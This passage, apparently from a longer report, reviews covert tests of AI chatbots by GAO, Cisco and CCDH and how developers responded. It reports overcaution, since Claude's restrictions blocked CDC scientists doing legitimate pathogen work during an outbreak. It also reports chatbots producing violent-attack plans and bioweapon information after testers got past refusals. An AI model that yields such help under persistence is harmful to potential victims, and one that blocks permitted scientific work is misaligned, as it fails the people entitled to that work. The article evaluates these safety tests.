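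All four platforms produced a plan, each in less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the investigators triggered the safeguards every time. The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these obstacles with techniques that GAO calls common.

GAO could not test the plans by carrying them out, so it used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to judge whether they were feasible. This is much better than counting any affirmative answer as a success, as Cisco did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. But a plan that experts find sound can still fail because the attacker is clumsy, loses his nerve or attracts police attention.

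GAO acknowledged that the information was not new. It saw the danger in how quickly the chatbots assembled a workable plan, which took hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved properly, a tester would need a second group to plan the same attacks with only a search engine. GAO also cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators were presumably more patient than most people who ask a chatbot about violence, and knew better what a finished plan should contain.

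GAO labeled its results with the letters, so readers can't tell which results came from Grok or any other named platform. One likely reason is that naming the platforms could tell an attacker which one to use for which purpose. Names would also have invited an unfair comparison, because each platform faced only one scenario. A company whose chatbot was assigned the bombing scenario would have looked worse than one whose chatbot was assigned the grid scenario, even if both chatbots would have helped with either.

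Because GAO identified the companies only by letter, none of them had to explain a particular failure, either. GAO interviewed officials from all four, who generally said that their companies would continue to improve the safety of their platforms, a promise that is hard to hold them to. CCDH and CNN named the companies and got at least a few specific replies.

### Cisco's range from 8% to 88%

GAO's result was the same for all four platforms, but a 2026 test by Cisco found large differences between models. Cisco's researchers tried to get information about biological weapons from 15 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Their success rate ranged from 8% to 88% depending on the model, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. They got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation.

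Cisco's range covers individual models rather than companies. Developers sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones and may protect the small ones less, so one company could have made both the most and the least resistant of the 15. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells AI security products, as it did when it tested R1. But a gap of 80 percentage points is difficult to dismiss, and the low end of the range shows that a developer can block most such attempts.

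Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough, and GAO's experience supports her claim.

A low success rate can come with restrictions that block legitimate work, which Cisco did not measure. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions had blocked scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information on pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. Restrictions can also be too weak. After an upgrade in the summer of 2025, hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. Experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts.

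### Does cooperation go with safer products?

On this evidence, a developer's cooperation with outside assessors does not reliably predict how its chatbot will perform in covert tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had given government testers similar access by late 2025, yet ChatGPT helped CCDH's simulated teenagers about twice as often as Claude did. Meta filled in Stanford's transparency form and answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, but its chatbot was the second worst of the ten tested. DeepSeek did neither, and its chatbot fell into the same broad group as Google's and Microsoft's.

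All four companies in GAO's test had agreed to government testing by the date Raw Story gives for the test. Google and xAI had signed only that month, too late for the agreements to have changed much, but OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with the government testers for far longer. The five companies Cisco tested had all cooperated with outsiders in some way, so whether a company cooperates at all can't explain the range of results Cisco found.

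One explanation is that the government testers have mostly worked on hacking, biological weapons and the hijacking of agents. Officials were worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). A company can do excellent work with CAISI on these risks without training its chatbot to notice when a boy who wants revenge on bullies starts asking about weapons.

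The result for Snapchat's My AI also suggests that a company's choices about its own product matter a good deal. Gizmodo describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, but it refused more than half of the requests, while ChatGPT helped with 61%. Snapchat may have given the model stricter instructions or added filters. Ten chatbots are too few to rule out a modest link between cooperation and safety, but anyone choosing a chatbot for a teenager would learn more from CCDH's table than from a list of companies with testing agreements.

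### Fixes, new models and a missing retest

Meta's reply to the CCDH test passes two of the five checks. The company said it acted after the finding and because of it. It did not describe the fix, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix matches the problem, and nobody is known to have retested Meta AI.

Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models, which they would have released anyway. A newer model isn't necessarily safer. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a new approach to answering sensitive questions. CCDH tested it with prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and found harmful content in 53% of its responses, compared with 43% for the older model, according to a presentation of CCDH's work by Kaun (2026).

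The same caution applies to Claude's good result. Hart reported that CCDH's researchers questioned whether Claude would do as well again, because Anthropic had rolled back a long-standing safety pledge after the tests. A change in company policy is weak evidence about how a chatbot answers teenagers, but by March the results were at least two months old. GAO's results were about six months old when they became public.

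OpenAI has made the most visible changes since then. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds, with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and sexual or romantic conversations, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). Those subjects are closer to the ones CCDH tested in 2025 than to the subject of the violence test.

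On 30 October OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT will say about violence and weapons, and a plan to let it end chats that fixate on violence. It also said it had referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter, Bot Mutiny reported. The new limits address problems that both CCDH and GAO had found. GAO had completed its report two weeks before the announcement and had interviewed OpenAI officials for it, so the company probably knew the results before the public did.

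But OpenAI had a more pressing reason to act. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned an account of hers eight months earlier over activity linked to violence but had not told the police. The family of an injured girl sued the company in March. The referrals to law enforcement look like a response to that case. The covert tests may have added to the pressure for the other limits, but OpenAI is not known to have mentioned the tests.
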